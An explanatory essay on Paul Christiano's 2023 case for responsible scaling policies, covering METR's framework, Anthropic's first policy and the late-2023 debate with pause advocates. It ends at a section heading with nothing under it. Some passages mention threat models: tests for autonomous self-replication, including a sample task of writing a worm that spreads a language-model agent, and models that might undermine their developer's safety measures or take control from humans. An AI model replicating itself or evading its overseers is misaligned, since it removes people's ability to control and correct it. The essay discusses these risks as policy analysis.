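# Paul Christiano's 2023 case for responsible scaling policies as a path to an AI pause

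## Responsible scaling policies and calls for a pause in 2023

In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and what it will do if a model's abilities go beyond that limit. "Scaling" here means making AI systems more capable, through more computing power or better methods. The first RSP appeared in September 2023. On 24 October, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended the idea in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post for readers who wondered how voluntary promises by companies would affect regulation, and whether it would be better to stop scaling.

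Christiano had a large part in the idea he was defending. In October 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* as the former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on making models behave as people intend. There he had led the invention of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. He had since founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, tested models for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals was preparing to leave the centre and become an independent organisation, now called METR.

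Christiano also sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The trust was eventually to choose most of Anthropic's board. He therefore had a role in the company's governance when he reviewed its policy, which followed his own framework. His review was favourable, with reservations.

### How a responsible scaling policy works

The standard early account is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which the team put online in September 2023 and revised a month later. It credits Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design". A good RSP, on this account, has five parts, and each part answers a question:

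- Limits: which observations about a model's abilities would show that further scaling is unsafe, or might well be?
- Protections: which of the developer's present safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risks?
- Evaluation: how will the developer catch early warning signs promptly?
- Response: if a model goes past the limits and protections cannot improve quickly, is the developer ready to pause, and to treat the dangerous model with enough caution?
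- Accountability: how can outsiders check that the developer is keeping its word, criticise the policy, and see that nobody changes it in a rushed or opaque way?

The first four parts make up an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, protection Y must be in place. METR's main example is biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already. A future language model might supply that expertise to people who lack it, for instance by giving a would-be terrorist detailed guidance on laboratory protocols, so the developer commits to test its models for this ability.

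If a test finds that a model can help with such a weapon, the developer must make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get that help. It can do this through some mix of usage restrictions, monitoring and training the model to refuse. Its information security must also be strong enough to stop any malicious actor from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it.

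The restrictions depend on which protection is missing. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. A developer that cannot prevent theft must secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with the same ability until its security is good enough. This second restriction applies to development because a thief can remove the safeguards, which makes it risky even to possess the model. The result is a conditional pause, which begins only when a stated danger sign appears without adequate protections. The pause ends once those protections are in place, and the developer may then continue to offer the model, whose knowledge of biology is presumably also useful for medical research.

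METR thought that if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly lead to such a model, sufficient protections might require major advances in the science of AI safety. An RSP might then commit a developer to an indefinite pause.

METR hoped that this structure would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt if dangerous abilities appeared and continue otherwise. METR acknowledged that this argument depends on the evaluations being accurate enough. It also granted that the science of such evaluations was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch the warning signs without constant false alarms. This is a large uncertainty, because a test that misses a dangerous ability would not trigger the pause.

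METR also did not expect voluntary policies to contain the risk by themselves. It wanted RSPs to serve as practice for regulation. Companies would run the tests, outsiders would criticise the results, and regulators would later have working procedures to copy or tighten and experienced people to hire.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic adopted the first responsible scaling policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Version 1.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes that were directly caused by an AI model, would not have been possible without it, and were on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), tiers of required protections based on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials.

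ASL-1 is for systems that plainly pose no such risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 is for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Such a model may give information about bioweapons, but the information is either too unreliable to be useful or available through a search engine. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level and thought its competitors' models probably belonged there too.

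A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. It also reaches ASL-3 if it shows early signs of being able to replicate autonomously, meaning that it could copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help.

Anthropic gave a numerical test for the second criterion. It listed five sample tasks of a kind that a human expert could finish in roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model has to write a worm, a program that spreads by itself, that carries a working language model agent onto badly secured machines. A model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten tries, and it meets the threshold if it passes half of the tasks. Anthropic called these tasks placeholders and wrote that they would almost certainly change substantially. It gave no comparable number for misuse because it was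 still working out with biosecurity experts which threats to test for.

Anthropic committed to two sets of protections for ASL-3 models. Before training one, it would strengthen its security so that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. It would deploy one only if world-class experts had attacked the system for many hours without extracting anything that would significantly help cause a catastrophe.

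The timing of the tests matters because a company needs to detect a threshold before its models pass it. Anthropic promised to test every three months, and also whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed without any improvements in technique. Anthropic also aimed to design the tests with a safety margin, so that they would trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the real danger level. A model that just missed triggering one test could then grow at most fourfold before the next, which would keep it below that level. This works only if the company can tell how large its margin is.

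If a test gives a warning and the ASL-3 security measures are ready, Anthropic switches them on and training continues. If they are not ready, training pauses while the company studies the model, and one of three things follows:

- The company concludes that the test was too cautious. It then writes a new test, updates the policy and resumes.
- The model really is close to the next level. Training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its security measures in place.
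- The model has already passed the next level. Anthropic locks down the weights at once, and its senior executives consider whether to delete them.

Anthropic itself decides which of these situations it is in. The policy provided for outside audits only as a possibility at higher levels.

In the post announcing its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The policy itself stated explicitly that Anthropic would pause scaling, delay deployment or both in those circumstances. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It hoped that other developers would adopt similar rules, and that the wish to resume scaling would then push all of them to solve safety problems.

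Anthropic left the hardest part, defining ASL-4, for later because it considered such models too far from any that existed. It committed only to writing the definition and the tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Its early guess was that ASL-4 would require security against states and positive evidence that a model would not try to undermine its developer's safety measures. Nobody knew how to produce that evidence in 2023, so a pause at this level would probably last longest, but Anthropic had not yet set its terms.

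Anthropic could amend the policy if its board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it had to publish the amendment before acting on it. By May 2026, Anthropic had issued seven further versions, including a complete rewrite.

### The escape clauses

If a careful company pauses while careless rivals continue, it loses its lead, and the most advanced models end up with the people least worried about them. METR recognised that an RSP could therefore fail to reduce risk, or even increase it. It suggested that developers write some flexibility into their policies, an escape clause that critics soon focused on.

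Two conditions come first. The developer must believe that the risks from other actors' continued scaling are unacceptably high. It must also have exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. In that case, METR wrote, "in some scenarios they may continue scaling themselves". A developer that does so takes on several duties:

- It keeps working with states or other authorities towards immediate limits on scaling that would bind all developers, itself included.
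- It tells its employees, its board and state authorities explicitly that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe.
- It makes clear that AI systems, its own among them, pose catastrophic risks now, as opposed to hypothetical risks in the future.
- It remains accountable for the decision to proceed.

Rigorous testing continues throughout. Most executives would be embarrassed to tell a government that their product might cause a catastrophe and that they intend to keep improving it, and that embarrassment is presumably part of the purpose of these duties. But they are duties of candour and advocacy, and the developer can go ahead without any outside body's agreement. METR's list of those who must be told does not include the general public.

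Anthropic's own exception was narrower. The company could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions in "a situation of extreme emergency". For example, a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, might be scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

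An ordinary competitor with lax standards does not fit that description. This reading is consistent with a footnote elsewhere in the policy, where Anthropic wrote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' language models did. Still, the rogue state is only an example, and the policy does not define an extreme emergency.

### The demand for a pause

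Others wanted development to stop first. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May.

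Some people thought a six-month pause was far too short. A week after the letter, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that the moratorium on large training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide", without exceptions. The campaign group PauseAI took a similar position. *Tomorrow, the largest AI Safety protest ever*, an announcement by its supporters, listed demonstrations at seven locations in six countries for 21 October, three days before Christiano's post appeared.

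These proposals are stricter than an RSP and also place the burden of proof differently. Under an RSP, development continues until a test reveals a danger that the developer cannot handle. The March letter called for powerful systems to wait until there was well-justified confidence that their effects would be positive and their risks manageable. This difference may matter little in practice if the tests are good, but if they are poor, a developer with an RSP keeps going when a moratorium would have stopped it.

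The United Kingdom invited politicians, researchers and company executives to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In September its Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

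The same day, the UK Government published its own survey of good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The first of its nine processes is "responsible capability scaling", the RSP under a slightly different name. Developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular protections at each threshold, and prepare to pause if they reach one without the protections. The government added that the processes were not listed in order of importance and that none of them was binding policy. Anthropic welcomed the framework. Its reply to Donelan's request, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of Anthropic's own policy.

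An immediate pause had no such standing. PauseAI (2023), which protested at Bletchley Park on the first day of the summit, wanted an indefinite pause on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems), with regulation and hardware restrictions that would apply before training began. It quoted Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, as having already said that "Pausing AI development now would be premature". People who feared an AI catastrophe therefore had to decide within weeks whether to back the conditional pause that the government was circulating or hold out for the immediate one that Clifford had called premature.

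## What Christiano argued in October 2023

Christiano's case for the conditional pause starts from a premise that supporters of an immediate pause would mostly accept. AI developers, he wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, are not prepared to work with very powerful AI systems. They don't understand the science well enough to deploy superhuman systems without considerable risk, and they don't have the security or internal controls to train such systems safely in the first place. From there the argument runs roughly like this:

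1. If protective measures do not improve, development will have to pause at some point, and the only question is when.
2. The current risk is low enough that a company or country can defensibly carry on, provided it has a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to increasing risk.
3. A vague promise to improve safety at some later time is not such a plan, because AI systems may go on improving quickly.
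4. Developers should therefore set out the specific conditions under which they would pause, and publish them.

Christiano differs from the pause advocates on the second step, where he claimed only that continuing was defensible. He thought the safest course, in an ideal world, would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He gave no figure for the current risk, so a reader who suspects it is already too high has little to dispute.

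One commenter, who had helped draft the testing methods in Anthropic's policy, accepted the step for any single company or country but not for the world as a whole. They thought there was perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that further training and better supporting software could overcome the key limitations of existing AI agents. Because of that risk, they said that if they were in charge of the world, they would neither scale up current systems nor release them openly.

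Christiano also wanted a stricter policy than the one he was defending. He told another commenter that there was a small but non-negligible risk even before models reached ASL-3, the level at which Anthropic's stronger protections begin. Given a vote, he would have set a lower threshold or required stricter protections for any system bigger than LLaMA, a language model Meta had released that February. But he wrote that he was not the median voter, so he would state his view and then try to persuade people or find a workable compromise.

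Christiano expected published conditions to make the missing protections more urgent, and to make a pause more likely if developers couldn't put those protections in place quickly enough. He also expected them to let outsiders see what a company intends to do and debate whether it is adequate. A commenter suggested that their value depended on whether the companies were sincere, and that cynics could only wait and see. Christiano disagreed, saying that people could ask at once whether a policy would work if implemented, whether anyone outside the company verified it, which developers had no such policy, and how employees, the public and governments could push for something better. None of these questions requires trust in the company, although the answers matter only if somebody has the power to act on them.

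### Three kinds of pause

Christiano agreed with pause advocates that, if the world were united around minimising the risk of global catastrophe, a long-lasting and effectively enforced global pause on frontier AI would reduce that risk significantly further than RSPs could. The pause he described included a moratorium on developing and producing some types of computing hardware. But the world was not united around that goal, the pause would have other major drawbacks, and he thought it unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk. He therefore didn't want it to be the only option. He believed RSPs could deliver most of the benefit and would appeal to people with a wider range of beliefs.

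Christiano was less sure about a unilateral pause, in which the West stops large training runs while factories everywhere keep making better chips. He called its effect on catastrophic risk "more ambiguous" and gave two ways it could backfire. Computing power could accumulate during the pause, creating a hardware overhang that lets developers catch up faster once the pause ends, or AI development could move to countries with laxer rules. He did not estimate the size of either effect or say that they outweighed the time gained. Critics later disputed the overhang argument in particular.

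Christiano thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be using domestic regulation. A government might require developers to add protective measures before they train any model larger than existing ones. Some of these measures, such as major improvements in information security or risk evaluation, could take a fairly long time, in which case the rule would in effect cause a temporary pause. Or a government might limit how fast the effective training compute of frontier models grows, which would let society adapt more gradually and make surprises less likely.

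The first of these rules is much stricter than Anthropic's policy. It would apply to the next larger model whether or not any test had found a dangerous ability, so on this point Christiano was asking governments for more than any company had promised. It is also a unilateral measure, and he did not explain why it would avoid the problems of a unilateral pause. Presumably he thought shorter delays would let less hardware accumulate and drive fewer developers abroad.

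### From voluntary policies to regulation

Christiano thought regulation was needed alongside RSPs. He expected that some developers would never adopt RSPs and that those who did would lack adequate oversight, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer. He considered the expected risk large, with some chance of a catastrophe surprisingly soon. He wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately and that international coordination would eventually have to follow.

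He claimed that RSPs would make such regulation easier to achieve. Like METR, he expected regulators to build on what companies had already tried, and he thought that evidence of existing practice could help justify a rule. He also argued that once leading developers had conceded that safe development might need serious precautions, a legislator who proposed them would look less extreme.

Christiano's support for RSPs depended heavily on this claim. He said he would have "significant reservations" about them if he believed they would make regulation harder. Yet he offered little evidence for the claim. He said he was not an expert on policy, and he relied on his impression that people with more expertise broadly agreed with him. He added that he had mostly seen RSPs discussed, and had advocated them himself, in situations where the most likely alternative seemed to be less action. That comparison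 favours RSPs, but a comparison with a strong law that voluntary promises might delay would not.

### His review of Anthropic's policy

Christiano called Anthropic's policy a significant step in the right direction and hoped other developers would face pressure to do at least as well. He most valued that it named concrete test results that would move a model to ASL-3. He put the probability that this threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%".

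A comment under the post, apparently by Christiano, helps to explain this confidence. The commenter had advocated testing for autonomous replication because replication is probably easier than almost anything catastrophic, such as organising a coup or developing superhuman weapons. A model should therefore pass this test before it can cause a catastrophe. But the commenter also saw a "meaningful probability" of catastrophe by the time a model can replicate, unless much more comprehensive evaluations are in place.

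How testers draw out a model's abilities also matters. The commenter who had helped draft the methods said testers should first train the model on similar tasks, then spend about $1,000 of computing power on each task. Failure under those conditions is better evidence of safety than failure after a few casual attempts.

Christiano also praised Anthropic for its ASL-3 security goal and its promise to define ASL-4 in advance. He welcomed the early guidance on ASL-4, though he expected security against determined states to be extremely difficult.

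He also criticized many of the same provisions. He thought the tests were concrete but extremely rough, and that their relation to actual risk needed to be clearer. Outsiders could have no confidence in Anthropic's security until someone worked out suitable audits and simulated attacks, and to his knowledge nobody had. Board approval would make changes to the policy deliberate, but independent oversight would be better. He wanted more detail on ASL-4 so that people could debate the conditions. If Anthropic couldn't supply it yet, he wanted a clearer account of how the company would decide whether its protections were adequate.

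He invited more criticism that identified specific ways an RSP would fail to manage risk. Such criticism could push developers to improve and show policymakers why the law needed to go further.

### The risk figures

Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. He thought that clearer signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements for protective measures could then probably lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause when the protections were plainly inadequate.

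Christiano wrote that a tenfold cut would still leave a lot of risk, and that people could reasonably complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction were not being "responsible". If 1% is the risk left after a tenfold cut, the risk beforehand was about 10%, but the post never states that figure. It also gives no estimate for a weak RSP or for Anthropic's policy as it stood. Christiano said only that preliminary policies like Anthropic's "meaningfully reduce risk".

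He added that a more pessimistic person might expect a 10% or greater risk of global catastrophe even if every developer had a very good RSP. Such a person must think that RSPs reduce risk by less than the tenfold estimate, since a 10% risk after a tenfold cut means a 100% risk before it.

*What's up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* (2023) is a dialogue between Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt. One participant, apparently Greenblatt, agreed with most of Christiano's post but guessed that RSPs would reduce the risk by "maybe 5x". He also started from a somewhat higher estimate of the risk, so he did not think RSPs would bring it down to 1%.

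### The dispute over the tenfold estimate

The forecaster Eli Lifland found the tenfold claim "wild". He thought the outcome depended largely on the difficulty of alignment, meaning how hard it is to make powerful AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. He doubted that the effort required would fall within the range that people would make in fairly normal circumstances. Even with near-perfect tests, he expected RSPs to produce a pause of a few years at most, which would not help much if the problem needed far longer. He forecast that a strong international treaty, if it came into force, would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%. In March 2026 he noted that he no longer agreed with this forecast, but he did not give a new one.

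Christiano's answer shows that he meant something demanding by "very good". He was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", and if alignment proved extremely difficult, a very good RSP would in effect require a much longer pause. He did not know whether such a pause was feasible. The tenfold figure reflected the chance of getting evidence of the danger before a catastrophe, assuming very good implementation, so it was not a forecast of what RSPs would achieve in practice. He wrote that almost all of the risk came from the likelihood that people would fail to manage dangers they had already seen.

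An example with invented numbers, not Christiano's, shows how much this condition matters. Suppose an RSP averts a catastrophe only if the tests detect the danger in time and the response then works. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the policy averts 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, leaving 9.75% of the original risk. If detection stays at 95% but the response works only half the time, the policy averts 47.5% of the catastrophes, leaving 52.5% of the risk.

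Poor detection would weaken these estimates as much as a poor response would. Christiano worried mainly about the response because he thought detection was easier. Lifland doubted that anyone could reliably classify systems as safe or unsafe, especially near or above human level. Christiano replied that an RSP doesn't need this, only consistent standards that classify a system as unsafe in more than 90% of the cases where it is unsafe. Lifland thought that 90% was too low and that a stricter standard would mean a longer pause. Tests that catch exactly 90% of dangers would produce a tenfold cut only if every response succeeded, which supports his first point.

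They disagreed most about what a long pause could accomplish. Christiano thought circumstances would be far from normal once a $10 trillion industry had been paused for years over safety. He estimated that a high effort on alignment would be roughly a thousand times larger than a low one, and thought that AI systems, used with extreme caution, could multiply the work further. If alignment still remained unsolved, he saw a significant chance, "perhaps 50%", that people who understood the risk well enough could hold off on AI development for many years, until other technologies or new institutions changed the situation.

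A 50% chance of holding off would only halve the risk in cases where alignment stays unsolved, so a tenfold cut in total risk requires those cases to make up at most a fifth of the original risk. Christiano conceded that more than 10% of the risk might come from cases where people would have to pursue AI in a qualitatively different way to avoid catastrophe, though he thought good RSPs might push developers towards safer approaches. Lifland expected the hard cases to make up a much larger share of the risk. He first gave a thousandfold increase in effort only about a 5% chance of changing the outcome, and later said that about 20% seemed reasonable. Neither had much evidence to offer, and Lifland asked whether any reader knew of research on how difficult alignment was likely to be.

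Lifland had also argued that interventions rarely have effects as large as tenfold. Another commenter replied that national and international policies sometimes might, and suggested the regulation of nuclear power, the regulation of medicines, and worker protection. The commenter gave figures only for worker protection, citing Wikipedia for a rate of fatal workplace accidents about 17 times lower in the Netherlands than in the United States, and about 22 times lower in the United States than in India. The commenter admitted not knowing what caused the differences, so this is weak evidence about regulation. Still, Lifland withdrew the argument. He raised his own estimate from about 1.15x to about 1.25x, so he now expected very good RSPs to remove about 20% of the risk instead of 13%, still far below the 90% implied by Christiano's figure.

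He and Christiano came closer to agreeing on what a very good RSP would require politically. Christiano acknowledged that he was probably picturing as much political will as a global moratorium would need, with export controls on countries that refused to join. He believed that RSPs of this quality would still need significantly less political will than an immediate moratorium, but called the point debatable. The tenfold estimate therefore applies to a much stronger arrangement than the voluntary policies companies were publishing that autumn.

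### Risks outside the estimate

Another commenter, apparently the computer engineer Wei Dai, asked which risks the claimed tenfold reduction covered. In an earlier post on his views about "doom", Christiano had put the probability of humanity going wrong in some other way during a period of accelerated technological change at 15%, for instance by driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Dai thought the tenfold claim was misleading if it left out these dangers. He saw nothing in any RSP that addressed them, whereas a pause would by default at least give people more time to do so.

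Christiano agreed that RSPs would not address these risks, and thought that very few AI policies would. The omission is large. As a rough illustration, if the 15% is added to the 10% implied by his post, an RSP that cut the 10% to 1% and left the rest alone would lower the total from 25% to 16%. The two figures come from different posts and don't measure quite the same thing.

Christiano did not accept that this favoured a pause. He argued that a pause could reduce these other risks mainly by slowing technological development in general, and he wasn't sure that humanity was getting better prepared for them at any appreciable rate. If a pause mainly gave a very small group of people more time to think slowly, he thought its benefit was very small and would probably be outweighed by its accidental political and social effects. Dai answered that an idea can spread suddenly. For years, only a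 tiny community was interested in cryptographic money, until Bitcoin made it famous, and a pause would give concern about these risks more time to spread in the same way.

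## Objections from pause advocates and the replies, late 2023

Dai wanted a pause because it would give more time. Most of the other critics that autumn objected that RSPs would make a pause harder to get, or would make scaling look safer than it was. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Eli Lifland's topic page there, *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), lists posts whose titles range from *RSPs are pauses done right* to *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*.

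Two of the main defenders disclosed a stake in the outcome. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the first of those posts, was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had spent months helping to get RSPs adopted. His marriage to Anthropic's president gave him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether supporters of RSPs were hiding their views

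In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe, apparently his colleague Gabriel Alfour, accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They had met many people who privately thought that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, should stop. In public, these people backed something weaker to be taken seriously. Leahy and Gabe held that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the motive.

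Leahy and Gabe wrote that RSP supporters talked much more about RSPs than about wanting a stop, so people kept telling the two of them that they were a minority and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. By their account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence" and wrote that his RSPs were serving to "safety-wash" scaling.

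Leahy and Gabe were right that some supporters of RSPs would have preferred a stop, but their charge of silence was soon out of date, because three of those supporters said so openly. Christiano wrote, in a post published at almost the same time, that an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world. Karnofsky went further in *We're Not Ready*. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI somewhere between 10% and 90% if people developed such AI soon and on something like the current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause on general improvements to AI, on the relevant algorithmic research and on making more of the most useful chips, and it might last for decades. The commenter who had helped to draft Anthropic's tests also said that they would not scale up current systems if they ran the world.

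One commenter rejected the definition of lying, arguing that somebody who would like a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more achievable, and is dishonest only if they misstate their preference. Another asked whether most people at the AI companies and at Open Philanthropy believed that all progress should stop, because if they didn't, the authors were mistaking disagreement for deceit.

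A commenter on Christiano's post made a milder version of the complaint, wanting his sentence about a global pause "shouted from the rooftops" because the public would otherwise hear "responsible scaling policy" and conclude that it was safe to carry on. Hubinger agreed that a good enough pause would solve the problem, but he didn't think experts should have to campaign for it. He thought that pressuring scientists to endorse the most extreme policy when it was not the best one available had harmed many causes, and he compared the demand to requiring climate scientists to call for the end of capitalism.

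The critic replied that nobody had asked for an endorsement. An expert can say in two sentences that one policy would solve the problem and that another is more likely to be adopted. The critic wanted RSPs and the documents promoting them to include such a statement, so that everyone with influence over policy would know that experts doubted only whether a pause was achievable. Hubinger's analogy doesn't address this request, which Christiano had already met. METR met it in part. Its page originally introduced RSPs as one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but the later introduction warns that voluntary commitments will be insufficient and describes RSPs as a first step.

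### The dispute over the name

Even people who liked the content of RSPs often disliked the name. In *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the name implied that the speed of scaling is what matters most for acting responsibly, that responsible scaling is clearly possible, and that a company should continue scaling by default. He thought all three were false and proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, preferred this term, although it left out the protective measures. He agreed that the existing name was misleading but doubted that this did much harm.

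Joe Collman, a frequent critic in the comments, preferred the name "responsible training and deployment policy". He pointed out that a "responsible fishing policy" assumes that fishing will continue. Siméon Campos, who wrote the risk management critique, suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments", a name that would also discourage governments from treating the policies as model laws.

Christiano conceded that the name might be wrong. He saw some value in developers publicly claiming to act responsibly, because critics could then attack them whenever they failed to defend the claim. But he thought it would be bad if the word "responsible" gave a false sense of security. The UK Government was by then promoting "responsible capability scaling", so the presumption that worried Habryka and Collman had already entered official guidance.

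### The comparison with ordinary risk management

Campos had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and was helping to write AI standards for European and international bodies. He compared METR's components of a good RSP with ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management. Under such standards, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, in both likelihood and severity. It then searches systematically for things that could go wrong, estimates the risk from each and reduces any risk that exceeds the limit. Afterwards it keeps monitoring and reports to the people affected.

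Campos thought RSPs skipped the early steps of risk management and went straight to monitoring. A test can show that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability, but passing it doesn't show that the overall risk is acceptable unless someone has estimated that risk.

Campos took an example from Anthropic's policy, which described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to be able to survive by itself in the real world. He asked whether this meant one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a figure below one in a thousand, and he considered one in ten and one in a hundred alarmingly high.

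One of METR's suggested thresholds for biological weapons had the same problem. A model would cross it by making most people with a life sciences degree about as effective at developing such weapons as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10% of graduates, which nobody could answer without a stated limit on risk. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one accident with core damage in 10,000 years.

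He also criticised the lack of any organised search for dangers that the developers had not thought of. At Fukushima many things went wrong at once, and the engineers at Chernobyl had not believed their accident was possible.

Campos's third major criticism was that every AI company could use the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause", to justify racing ahead, because every company considers itself one of the good ones. He thought the duty to inform the state would deter little if the government was so inactive that a company felt it had to step in. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause. Akash Wasil, who was otherwise very critical of RSPs, thought Anthropic was right to admit that it would break its policy if a bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe.

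Campos also cited estimates from forecasters and AI safety researchers around him of how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year. Several were above 1%, and they went as high as 5%, assuming that people could measure a model's abilities no better than they could then. He didn't report how many people he had asked, how he had chosen them or how they had arrived at their figures, so the estimates show little more than that some informed people were very worried. Greenblatt, who was at least as well informed, said in *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* that he was "not actually very worried" about ASL-3.

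Campos knew that an informal poll could not settle the matter and proposed a formal one. An independent body would choose a representative panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts. The panel would estimate, for instance, the yearly chance that Russia or China would steal an ASL-3 model, and the chance of a catastrophic accident before the ASL-4 tests triggered. The poll would have been cheap compared with training a model.

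Campos's comparison with nuclear power is less convincing. He acknowledged that engineers can assign low probabilities to reactor accidents largely because they understand reactors, and that nobody understood language models nearly as well. But he argued that nuclear engineers had started making such estimates in the 1970s, when they understood the risks poorly, and that this had made them more careful. That is a good reason to start estimating, but the first estimates for language models would have been very rough. He also granted that the existing ISO standards would need a lot of work before they suited general-purpose AI, and that experts from other industries considered them weak.

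Hubinger found Campos's critique frustrating. He agreed that current RSPs were insufficient, which Campos had spent nearly the whole post arguing. But he thought the important question was whether adopting them now would make better regulation easier or harder to get later, and that Campos had given this only one small paragraph.

### Dangers that nobody has thought of

Collman argued more forcefully that tests could miss unforeseen dangers. If developers fix all the problems they know about and then test for those same problems, a good result is little evidence that other problems are absent. He compared this to training a model on its test questions. He wanted developers to provide strong evidence that no unforeseen problem could cause a catastrophe, and to pause if they couldn't.

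Christiano agreed that unforeseen dangers were a valid reason for concern. But he told Collman that "you don't get to move the burden of proof by fiat," and that anyone who wanted governments or developers to act had to convince them that such a danger could cause a catastrophe before a company stopped. He also repeated that RSPs give critics specific plans to examine instead of vague assurances.

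Collman feared that regulation based on those plans would adapt only to dangers shown by concrete new evidence. He thought it would be simpler to cover unknown dangers explicitly from the start. He also thought Christiano underestimated how many people, especially in government, he could persuade before he needed to seek a compromise. They were partly answering different questions, since Collman was describing what safety would require and Christiano was describing what the people in charge could be persuaded to do.

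The LessWrong user aysja worried that measurements create an illusion of understanding. In aysja's example, neuroscientists record reaction times and brain activity while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, then publish the results as findings about attention, though many of them admit privately that they have no idea what attention is. In the same way, a stream of AI tests and metrics could convince both the public and the researchers that someone had the problem under control.

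In reply, Hubinger distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, from what he called safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. He considered the first mostly a solved problem in theory but agreed that nobody could yet do the second reliably. He therefore proposed relying on capability evaluations until models might be able to take control from humans. After that, a company would have to stop unless it could prove that it understood its model well enough to notice anything wrong that the other tests had missed.

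He wanted RSPs to leave the content of this proof explicitly unspecified, since any definition written in 2023 would be too easy to game. Collman replied that a policy could still name the people who must approve the test, for example by requiring the agreement of two out of three named researchers known for their caution. Failing that, he thought every page should carry a warning in huge red letters that the policy was inadequate to ensure safety. The panel is a good idea because it would have bound a company before anyone knew how to write the test. Presumably no company offered one because it would also have given outsiders a veto over the company's most valuable product.

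Collman doubted that even capability tests were as close to solved as Hubinger believed, because testers would have to draw out a model's abilities as well as anyone could later with tools that did not exist yet.

### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

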